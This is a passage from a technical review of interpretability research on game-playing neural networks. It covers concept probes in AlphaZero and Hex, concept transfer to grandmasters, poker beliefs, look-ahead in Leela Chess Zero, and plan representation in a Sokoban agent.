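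McGrath and colleagues use three baselines. The first, as in the Sokoban study, is a probe trained on the raw input, here 7,616 numbers describing the current board and the seven before it. The second is a probe trained on a network with random parameters. This network has learned nothing, but it spreads the input over 16,384 activations, which alone could make a concept easier to pick out. The third is a probe trained to predict random numbers, which tests whether the probe can fit arbitrary targets. It scored zero everywhere. The first two baselines also scored low for many concepts, so training must have made those concepts readable.

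The baselines cannot rule out that the network represents something else that usually accompanies the concept. A probe for king safety, for instance, might detect only whether the king has castled. Testing the probe on new positions from the same collection of games would not reveal this, because castling and safety are correlated there too.

The baselines also don't show that the network uses the information when it picks a move. One could edit the position to change a single concept and see how the move changes, but chess concepts are entangled, so an edit may change more than one. If a queen is pinned to its king, for example, moving the queen out of danger also exposes the king to check. Changing the network's activations instead avoids this problem, but it may put the network into a state that no real position produces. McGrath and colleagues did neither, and they describe their results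 as correlations.

### Representing and using a concept in Hex

Researchers can also test whether an agent uses a concept by looking at its behaviour. An agent whose network represents and uses a concept should play well in positions that require it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with such tests in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. They studied an AlphaZero-type agent that another researcher had trained for a 9×9 board. Its network had eight layers of 512 neurons.

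They chose nine concepts that Hex players teach to beginners. Seven are useful patterns, such as the bridge, which is two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. The other two are cells to avoid. A dead cell cannot affect the result no matter who fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead by replying to the opponent's move.

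For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards by placing the pattern at different locations and adding random enemy pieces. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's pieces at random. As a control, they made a second set of boards by rearranging the cells of every board in the same way. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but neighbouring cells no longer touch, so the patterns mean nothing in Hex. Selectivity is the accuracy of a probe on real boards minus the accuracy of a probe on shuffled boards. It was low for two patterns that arise along the edges. Probes detected these patterns easily on real boards, but also on shuffled ones, perhaps because the patterns have few possible locations.

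The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For the useful patterns, Lovering and colleagues arranged each board so the agent would win if it replied correctly and lose otherwise. This was necessary because the agent receives the same reward for a slow win as for a fast one. In one position it was certain to win, 49 of 100 continuations took more moves than necessary. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed the test if it never filled them during the rest of the game.

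By the end of training, the agent could win with all seven useful patterns, and probes could detect them in its network. But it still filled dead or captured cells in 25% of the tests, and the probes for these two concepts were less accurate. A player who is already winning loses nothing by filling a dead cell, so the wasted moves don't prove that the network fails to recognise dead cells. Lovering and colleagues describe the agent as sometimes either blind or indifferent to a winning move, and the tests cannot show which.

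Passing a test is also ambiguous, because the complete agent includes a tree search, which can find the reply to an attack on a bridge by trying out moves. During training, the agent began to pass the tests before the probes began to improve. The search succeeded first, then the policy network on its own. An agent can therefore behave as if it had a concept that its network does not yet represent in a form the probes can read. Every forced test also presents an opponent who is about to complete a chain, so an agent that generally blocks such chains might pass them all. But the agent did somewhat better on some patterns than on others, which suggests that the particular pattern mattered to some extent.

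In Hex, as in chess, how well the network represented a concept varied with depth. The last layers best represented a pattern that was connected to the edges and could win the game at once, while the middle layers best represented the same pattern when it stood alone in the middle of the board. The researchers suggest that an immediate win bears directly on the choice of move, which the network makes at the end, or that recognising one requires information from the whole board and hence more layers. They did not test either explanation or alter any activations to see whether the agent's moves would change.

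### Deriving a concept from the moves a search rejects

These probes can only find concepts that people have already named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that people might not know. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to another agent to help it solve a task, and represents each concept by a vector $v$ in the activation space of one layer.

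When AlphaZero searches from a position, it settles on one line of play and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assume that a concept explains the choice and that it is more strongly present along the chosen line. They run the network on the positions in both lines, which gives activations $z_t^+$ for the chosen line and $z_t^-$ for a rejected one at each step $t$, up to the end of the line at $T$. They then solve

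$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

The constraint requires the vector to score the chosen line at least as high as the rejected one at every step, and minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$ keeps the vector sparse. As written, a vector of zeros meets the constraint, so a working version has to require a positive gap between the two scores. Suppose a layer had only three activations, and subtracting the rejected line's activations from the chosen line's gave (2, 1, 0) at the first step and (2, −3, 1) at the second. If the gap must be at least 1, the solution is (0.5, 0, 0). It needs only the first activation, which is higher on the chosen line at both steps.

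Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They discard a pair of lines if the search rated the two almost equally, because the choice between them was probably arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the chosen line. Each adds further constraints, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the longer preprint, report tests of this approach on concepts with known labels. For themes from a collection of strategic chess puzzles, a vector derived from some positions satisfied its constraints on 92% of new ones. For the components of Stockfish's evaluation the figure was 76%. They also used the vectors for puzzle themes to steer the network:

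$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and $\beta$, set to 0.01, keeps the added vector small. The network then solved more puzzles on the same theme, and the gain was largest for the vectors that had done best on new positions. Changing the representation changed the moves, which is causal evidence that the Hex study lacks. But this test used themes that people had already labelled, not the concepts the researchers discovered later.

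### Filtering for teachability and novelty

To find unfamiliar concepts, Schut and colleagues started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero ranked different moves as best. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so it had presumably learned something that the weaker one had not. Most of the resulting vectors were of little use because they represented familiar concepts or applied to only a single position.

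The first filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collect prototypes, which are positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a rejected one at every step. The student is the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agrees with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The researchers train it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and test it on the rest. They train a second student on random positions from AlphaZero's games to measure how much of the improvement comes from general practice. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

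The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran the network on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games by strong human players. In layer 19, the last before the network splits into its policy and value heads, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those from human games spanned 7,857. The raw boards spanned nearly the same number in both sets (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans). This suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set, using the same number of directions for both. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, so fewer than 2% survived both. Because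 the filter compares positions that arise in games, a concept that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could still pass.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four of the world's best players took part in the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint reports the scores without names:

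| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player's gain amounts to a single puzzle.

One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle on this concept, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move and then retreats it, leaving Black with a weakness. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, and called AlphaZero's version clever after seeing it. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards. Another concept favoured space over material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on it before the lesson but rejected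 the correct move in another afterwards.

No comparison group studied unrelated positions, so part of the gain may come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The puzzles before and after also differed and may not have been equally hard. But the scoring may have missed some learning, because grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. The preprint says that all four players improved notably, while the published paper says only that the results suggest an improvement.

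The study shows that the vectors can select positions that have something learnable in common, and that both a network and a few people could learn from those positions. It doesn't establish that AlphaZero relies on these vectors when it chooses a move. The method also assumes that a single concept explains each choice of line and that AlphaZero represents that concept linearly.

### Hidden information in poker

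Unlike chess and Hex players, who see the whole board, poker players must act without seeing their opponents' cards. A good decision depends on a belief, which is a probability for each hand the opponents might hold. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, which they trained on more than two million written records of simulated six-player Texas hold'em hands. The simulated players had varied styles and based their decisions partly on estimates of their equity, meaning their chance of winning the hand.

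The researchers first probed for the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer about 98%. They then hid all private cards except one player's and probed for that player's equity. The predictions of the probe with the hidden layer had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, accounting for roughly a third of the variation. Both hand rank and equity were easiest to read from the early layers and became harder to read in later ones.

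The visible cards fully determine the rank of a hand, so the more powerful probe may have computed part of the rank itself, and the original cards should be easiest to recover from the early layers. Equity is closer to a belief because it concerns an uncertain outcome. But it depends heavily on a player's own cards, so a probe could predict it moderately well even if the network inferred nothing about the opponents' cards from their bets. Kamel and colleagues note that their data contained too few straights and flushes to probe for these hands.

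The model is also not an agent like the chess and Hex networks, because it learned to fill in missing parts of hand records and never played for reward. Equity influenced the simulated players' bets, so representing equity helps a network predict those bets whether or not it could play well. An agent that learned poker from winnings and losses would need beliefs to choose its actions, and it might represent them differently.

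## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The chess and Hex concepts in the previous section describe the current position, whereas look-ahead depends on information about future moves. Researchers first looked for it in Go and later found more direct evidence in chess.

### An early attempt with ladders in Go

Go players place stones on a 19×19 board and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. In a ladder, each of the attacker's moves forces a reply, and the stones form a staircase that runs to the edge of the board, where the attacker captures the defender's stones. A single defending stone in the staircase's path, called a ladder breaker, lets the defender escape. A person can look for a breaker by playing out the staircase mentally, so ladders seem a natural test of look-ahead.

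Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero judges ladders. Leela Zero is a convolutional Go network, distinct from Leela Chess Zero, with 40 blocks of layers. Each block has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board. Du made 50 pairs of boards, with a ladder breaker on one board in each pair. On average, the network gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of about 40% without a breaker and 3% with one.

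Du then copied activations from boards with a breaker into runs on boards without one. Copying a single channel, number 118, in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the breaker's full effect on the log-probability, enough to lower the move's probability from 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7%.

But channel 118 does not detect ladders. When Du moved one stone so that the ladder no longer existed, the network's move probabilities changed completely, while the channel's activations stayed nearly the same. The channel covers only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the other directions seem to have similar channels. The network was also much less accurate at judging ladders whose starting section was shorter or longer than usual. A stored detector for a defending stone further along the diagonal explains these findings better than a process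 that plays the ladder out. A feature can therefore control a judgement that seems to require foresight without representing any future move.

### One list of activations per square

Leela Chess Zero has a layout that makes future moves easier to look for. Its transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a word. Every square has its own list of 768 activations, which the 15 layers update in turn, and attention heads carry information from any square to any other. At the end, the network computes a score for moving a piece from square $s$ to square $t$:

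$$\text{score}(s \to t) = a(h_s)\cdot b(h_t)$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the final activations of the two squares, and $a$ and $b$ are small networks. A softmax turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. The score of a knight move to g6 thus depends directly on the activations of only two squares, the one the knight leaves and g6. Any other information about the position that affects the score has to reach those squares by the last layer.

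This led Jenner and colleagues to guess that the middle layers store future moves in the same way, on the squares those moves involve. The layout also lets them test the guess by replacing the activations of one square after one layer and leaving the other 63 squares alone.

### Finding positions that need calculation

They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known principal variation of at least three moves. A move here means one side's turn, so the first and third moves belong to the player who solves the puzzle and the second belongs to the opponent. Many of these puzzles are easy to solve by recognising a familiar pattern. To remove them, the researchers used a much weaker chess network with 390,000 parameters and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

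- The weak network gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was easy to predict.

About 22,500 puzzles remained after filtering. In one, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move loses a piece for nothing unless the rook move follows. Sacrifices like this are common in the filtered set. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering.

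Patching also needs a second board to copy activations from. A completely different position would change nearly all the activations and reveal little, so the researchers generated a few hundred small changes to each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. A change qualified if it brought Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but lowered the weak network's log-odds for that move by no more than 0.2. The researchers rejected changes that clearly improved the player's position, since these often just created a better move. From the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered the weak network's move probabilities least. In the example, the two boards differ on h6, a square on the file where the rook gives mate.

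### Patching one square at a time

For each square and each layer, the researchers patched the altered board's activations into the run on the original board and measured how far the log-odds of the winning move fell.

In the example, patching h6 has the largest effect in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the late layers. The effects of h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the boards differ only on h6 and the network computes the score of the knight move partly from g6. The architecture doesn't require h4 to matter, because no piece can land there until White's next turn.

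The same sequence appears on average across all the puzzles. Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 lowers the log-odds by an average of 1.88, the drop mentioned in the first section. For comparison, 61 squares remain after excluding the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. The largest effect among these squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

The square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where the reply lands on a square not shared with the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much processing, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. They got similar results when they repeated the experiment with the value head, measuring the log-odds of winning instead of the log-odds of the move, as expected given that the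 two heads share all 15 layers.

### Following the information between squares

If h4 holds information about the rook move, some component has to carry it to g6. An attention head computes a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of squares, and each weight sets how much information one square receives from another. Leela has 24 heads in each layer and 360 in total.

The researchers patched the output of one head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, this is the weight from h4 to g6.

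They then set only that weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. However, removing the single weight caused a smaller drop in most puzzles, so the network's choice of move cannot depend on it alone. In puzzles where the opponent's reply does not land on the first move's target square, setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had the larger effect. The finding about L12H12 therefore applies mainly to sacrifices.

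A related experiment tested whether the network uses the consequences of the third move. In some heads, the large weights connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks by inspecting examples. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the type of piece that moved. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent the move itself.

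In the example, this means blocking information from h4 in every rook head, except information going to d4. The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, so that there were further consequences to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

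### Reading the third move with a probe

Patching shows that the third move's target square matters, but not that its activations identify the third move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe that compares pairs of squares, as an attention head does. In the first step, it takes the target square of the first move, $t_1$, and estimates the probability that the third move will land on square $y$:

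$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}) + c\big)$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ each reduce a square's 768 activations to 32 numbers, and $c$ is a constant. The second step has the same form with new matrices and predicts the third move's starting square from its target square. In the example, the first step starts from g6 and should pick h4 out of the 64 squares, and the second starts from h4 and should pick d4.

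The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. The probe's first step was most accurate after layer 12, where it found the correct target square in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random parameters reached 15%.

These probes are much larger than the 160-weight probes of the Sokoban study. The first step has about 49,000 weights and learned from fewer than 16,000 puzzles, so the comparison with a random network is essential. This comparison shows that Leela's training made the third move much easier to read. But a random network also lacks simpler features, such as which squares a rook attacks, and the probe, rather than Leela, might be combining such features to predict the move. The patching results make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because they show that the same square affects Leela's choice.

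### Further ahead, and in different types of position

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same methods to longer lines in the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares. The labels for five-move and seven-move puzzles work the same way.

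The fifth move's target square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle, but by very different amounts. The size of the effect depended on the squares of the last three moves:

| Last three moves | Example | Effect of patching the fifth move's target |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures on the player's square, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | Strong |
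| All three moves land on different squares | 11234 | Moderate |
| The player captures on the square where the opponent has just moved | 11233 | Weak |

The effects for the third move follow the same order, with the largest in type 112 puzzles and the smallest in type 122. The order holds only partly for the seventh move. L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move's target in the first two types of puzzle in the table, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. Exceptions include type 12334 puzzles, where the head carries information from the third move although the pattern predicts the fifth.

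Cruz concludes that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead. That count includes the current move and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because patching its target square has a small effect and probes predict that square only slightly more accurately from Leela than from a random network. Probes can also predict the opponent's moves, although patching the target squares of those moves has little direct effect.

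Which heads matter also depends on the type of position. L12H12 has its strongest effect when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more in longer lines without checkmate. In puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head stands out. The circuit that Jenner and colleagues found is therefore one of several, and their averages over all puzzles hid much of this variation.

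### Could stored patterns produce the same results?

The patching results count against the idea that the network relies only on simple heuristics about the current position, because h4 would then have no special connection with a knight move to g6. The results for the rook heads also count against it, because blocking heads for the wrong piece did little.

A more elaborate heuristic account fits these results better. A reader of the paper's announcement argued that the network may have learned patterns that span several moves. For example, a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. To recognise this pattern, a network would also need to check whether a rook can reach h4, and it might well store the answer on h4. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*,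 the same reader points out that any network that solves such puzzles must make this information available somehow. The dispute is over whether the network does so by look-ahead, repeatedly predicting a move and evaluating the position that follows, or uses a stored pattern to go straight from the current position to the sacrifice.

According to a reply in the same exchange, the difference is a matter of degree. A network could learn the pattern for those exact squares, or one mechanism that also covers their mirror image on the other side of the board. The more positions a single mechanism covers, the more it resembles a general procedure for looking ahead.

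The evidence lies between a general look-ahead procedure and a separate memory for each tactic. Heads for each type of piece work across thousands of puzzles, and L12H12 handles the third and fifth moves in similar ways, which is hard to explain with separate memories. But the mechanism also depends heavily on whether the opponent recaptures on the same square and whether the line ends in mate, as expected of specialised patterns but not of a general procedure. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. Positions with unfamiliar tactics could help to distinguish the two, since stored patterns should fail there first. The reader who raised the objection began collecting puzzles with surprising solutions for this purpose, but put the project on hold.

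The choice of puzzles also limits the conclusion. Jenner and colleagues selected positions that seemed to require look-ahead, and they do not claim that Leela uses it everywhere. They left out every puzzle that Leela fails to solve, so their results cannot show how often it represents a winning line but plays something else.

### One line or several

Even if Leela looks ahead, it may not search, because search also requires comparing several possible lines. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network represents the single best line. A network could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a generally safe move. Jenner and colleagues had anecdotal evidence that Leela sometimes compares lines, but found this hard to test systematically.

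In the AXRP podcast episode *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), the interviewer proposed a more direct test. It would use a position where a player can force mate by starting with either a knight or a rook, and the network chooses the knight. The experimenter would block the later knight move inside the network and see whether the network switches to the rook. Jenner replied that the team had tried a few experiments of this kind but the paper contained little about them.

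Cruz later ran a similar test on positions with two good lines. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, each continuation had to be nearly forced, and neither line could end in checkmate. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions, and the groups in the main results contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. Patching the target square of one line's third move often made the other line's first move more likely.

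This suggests that the network represents both lines at once, which the earlier experiments could not show. But it does not establish that the network compares them before the output, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one first move helps the other. If moves A and B both start at 50%, lowering B's score by 1 raises A's probability to 73%, even if A's score stays the same. L12H12 also seemed to handle the two lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to the same line's first move but hardly any between the lines.

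Cruz built a few positions by hand with two different ways to force mate. In these, L12H12 did connect squares in one mating line with squares in the other. In one position, Leela played neither mate, although the head's largest weights still involved the squares of both, if only weakly. A tree search that had found either mate would have played it.

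## Planning inside a Sokoban agent

The chess experiments found information about later moves inside Leela, but they could not establish whether the network generates possible lines of play, evaluates them and rejects the bad ones. Researchers have come closer to an answer with an agent that plays Sokoban. Its network runs several rounds of computation before each move and keeps its activations in a grid that matches the board, so researchers can watch a route form square by square.

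### Why Sokoban requires foresight

Because the player cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. In the small invented board below, b is a box, t is a target, # is a wall and dots are open floor. Walls surround the whole board.

```
     A  B  C  D
1    .  .  .  .
2    .  b  .  .
3    .  .  #  .
4    .  #  #  t
```

The player can push the box right by standing on A2, or down by standing on B1. Both pushes bring the box one square closer to the target. But the push down puts the box on B3, where it can never move again. The player would have to stand on B4 to push it up or on C3 to push it left, and both squares are walls. The only solution is to push the box right to D2 and then down to D4.

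With four boxes, the agent can also fail by using one box to block the corridor that leads to another, or by putting a box on the only target that another box could have reached. Sokoban belongs to a class of problems, called PSPACE-complete, for which no known method stays fast as the puzzles grow.

### The agent and the benefit of extra thinking steps

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested whether a network without any built-in planning procedure could learn to behave like a planner. Their architecture, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC, combines convolution with a type of recurrent layer called an LSTM. The version that most later studies use works as follows:

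1. An encoder turns the observation into a grid with 32 numbers for each square.
2. Three recurrent layers process the grid one after another. Each layer has a hidden state made of 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board.
3. The three layers run three times with the same weights. Each round is called a tick, and the last layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick.
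4. After the third tick, a small network turns the last layer's state into action probabilities and a value.

The agent runs nine layers of computation before each move and carries its hidden states over to the next move. Each convolutional kernel covers a three-by-three block of squares, so detailed information travels one square per layer. A separate shortcut sends every square a summary of the whole board.

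After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen. A large convolutional network without memory solved 96%, and a network whose structure imitates a search tree solved 57%. The agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues also made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. These thinking steps add computation but no new information. With them, the agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels (those a weaker agent had failed ten times). A recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

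In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six thinking steps. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box in those levels onto a target about four steps too early. The extra computation seems to help mainly by preventing an early push that makes the level unsolvable.

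The agent also gains time on its own by sometimes walking in a small loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops begin within the first five steps of a level, and six forced thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early ones. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the path it had taken after the loop for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. In another experiment, they trained agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in loops, while the total time spent on both stayed about the same.

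Bush and colleagues built levels that require varying amounts of foresight. A box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor. Another target lies at the entrance, with another box next to it. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. Without any thinking steps, the agent solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridor, which was two squares long. To solve half of the levels with corridors of 6, 10 and 14 squares, it needed one, two and three thinking steps respectively. This pattern would be expected if information about the far box has to travel back along the corridor before the agent commits itself, but it does not show what kind of information travels.

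### Two concepts for each square

Bush and colleagues looked for two concepts that an agent could use to represent a plan. For each square, the first is the side from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

When an agent is about to solve the invented board, the value of the box concept is "right" on B2 and C2, "down" on D2 and D3, and "never" everywhere else. Together, these values describe the box's whole route. Once the box has left B2, the value there changes to "never".

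The researchers collected activations from 3,000 episodes and trained separate probes for each of the three layers. The 1×1 probes, described in the first section, have 160 weights and use only the square in question. The 3×3 probes also use the eight squares around it and have 1,440 weights. For comparison, the researchers trained baseline probes of both sizes on the raw board.

Most squares have the value "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If 90% of squares had this value, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. Bush and colleagues used the macro F1 score instead. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of squares with that value that it identifies. The macro score is the average F1 over the five values. The probe that always predicts "never" would score 0.95 on that value and 0 on the other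 four, so its macro score would be 0.19.

In all three layers, the activation probes scored far higher than the baselines on 1,000 new episodes. Adding the surrounding squares helped the baselines considerably but improved the activation probes very little. The network therefore stores its information about a square's future mostly at that square.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar probes on harder levels in 2024, using activations from all three layers at once. The probes' F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

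### How the decoded plan develops

A probe could predict pushes well by detecting the agent's habits, as discussed in the first section. Bush and colleagues therefore looked at how the predictions change before the agent moves. In each of 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for five steps, which added 15 ticks, and decoded the two concepts after every tick. The F1 scores rose over the ticks in every layer, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent eventually did.

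Drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded box directions mostly formed connected routes between boxes and targets. Some routes grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick.

Some routes also disappeared. In one level, the shortest route led a box down into a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. This route was present after the first tick, but a longer one replaced it over the following ticks. In another level, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, the only one the upper box could reach. The lower box's route then changed to a different target.

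Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the arrows changed to lead around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only some levels. The network even produced routes in levels with no agent, although in some of these the finished plan later faded for unknown reasons.

The researchers designed the levels in these examples to produce clear pictures, so the examples show what can happen but not how often. The agent's behavior goes beyond habit, because a habit would not normally produce a bad route and then replace it before the agent has moved.

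### Making the agent follow a different plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 25 levels with a short and a long path for the agent, and 25 with a short and a long path for a box. They rotated and reflected the levels to get 200 of each kind. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option.

The researchers intervened by adding vectors from the trained 1×1 probes to the agent's activations. They added the vector for "never" on squares along the short option, and the vector for the direction that leads along the long option at its start. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long option. As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors from random probes, scaled to a similar length.

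| Layer changed | Agent takes long path: trained vectors | Random vectors | Box takes long route: trained vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the agent's path, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent quite often. The trained vectors worked much more consistently. The decoded plans also changed after the interventions. Their arrows showed the agent's entire new route, although the researchers had inserted a direction on only one square of it.

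The effect was weaker on ordinary hard levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) changed the activations so that the box probe would read a different direction on the box's current square. The box went in that direction in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked. The corresponding figures for the agent probe were 7.1% and 20.7%.

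Many of the failed box interventions would have pushed a box into a position from which it could not reach a target. The network may have rejected these pushes because of their consequences. But the researchers suggest that the interventions may have failed because they changed only one square and left contradictory information on the others. The low figures for the agent probe probably reflect the choice of situations. The agent's own path matters mainly while it is walking between boxes, the situation Bush and colleagues had built into their levels.

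### How the weights build a plan

Probes can locate a plan without explaining how the network constructs it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the explanation in the weights. Their network has the same architecture as the one Bush and colleagues studied but was trained for longer, on two billion steps.

They inspected all 96 channels of the three hidden states and found that many of them can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They call such channels path channels:

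| Type of channel | Number |
|---|---|
| Future pushes of a box in one direction | 20 |
| Future steps of the agent in one direction | 10 |
| Future movements in several directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three rows are the 59 path channels. Some of these channels are short-term, covering roughly the next ten steps, and others are long-term, covering steps 10 to 50. This lets the network plan two pushes from the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one has happened, and then moves to a short-term channel.

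An LSTM layer normally mixes its new input with a stored memory. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the memory carried over from the previous step with its average value, which lowered the share of solved levels by about 21%. They concluded that most levels don't depend on it, so that a simpler formula approximates the hidden state $h$:

$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j)$$

$$o = \tanh(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{\text{below}} + W_2 * h_{\text{previous}} + b)$$

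Here $\mu$ and $b$ are constants, $e$ is the encoder's output, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the state of the preceding layer, and $h_{\text{previous}}$ is the layer's own state one tick earlier. The symbol $*$ stands for convolution, which computes a weighted sum over each square and its neighbours. The quantities $i$ and $j$ have the same form as $o$, with their own weights, and $j$ lies between 0 and 1. Each new activation thus depends on the activations around it one tick earlier, and the kernels $W$ determine how a plan spreads.

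Different kernels perform different parts of the work:

- **Starting a route.** Kernels that respond to the image activate path channels around boxes, targets and the agent.
- **Extending it.** A forward kernel connects "right" on one square to "right" on the next square to its right, where the box would arrive. A backward kernel makes the same connection in reverse. Turn kernels connect different directions, for example "right" on one square to "down" on the next. They have smaller weights, so routes tend to continue straight on.
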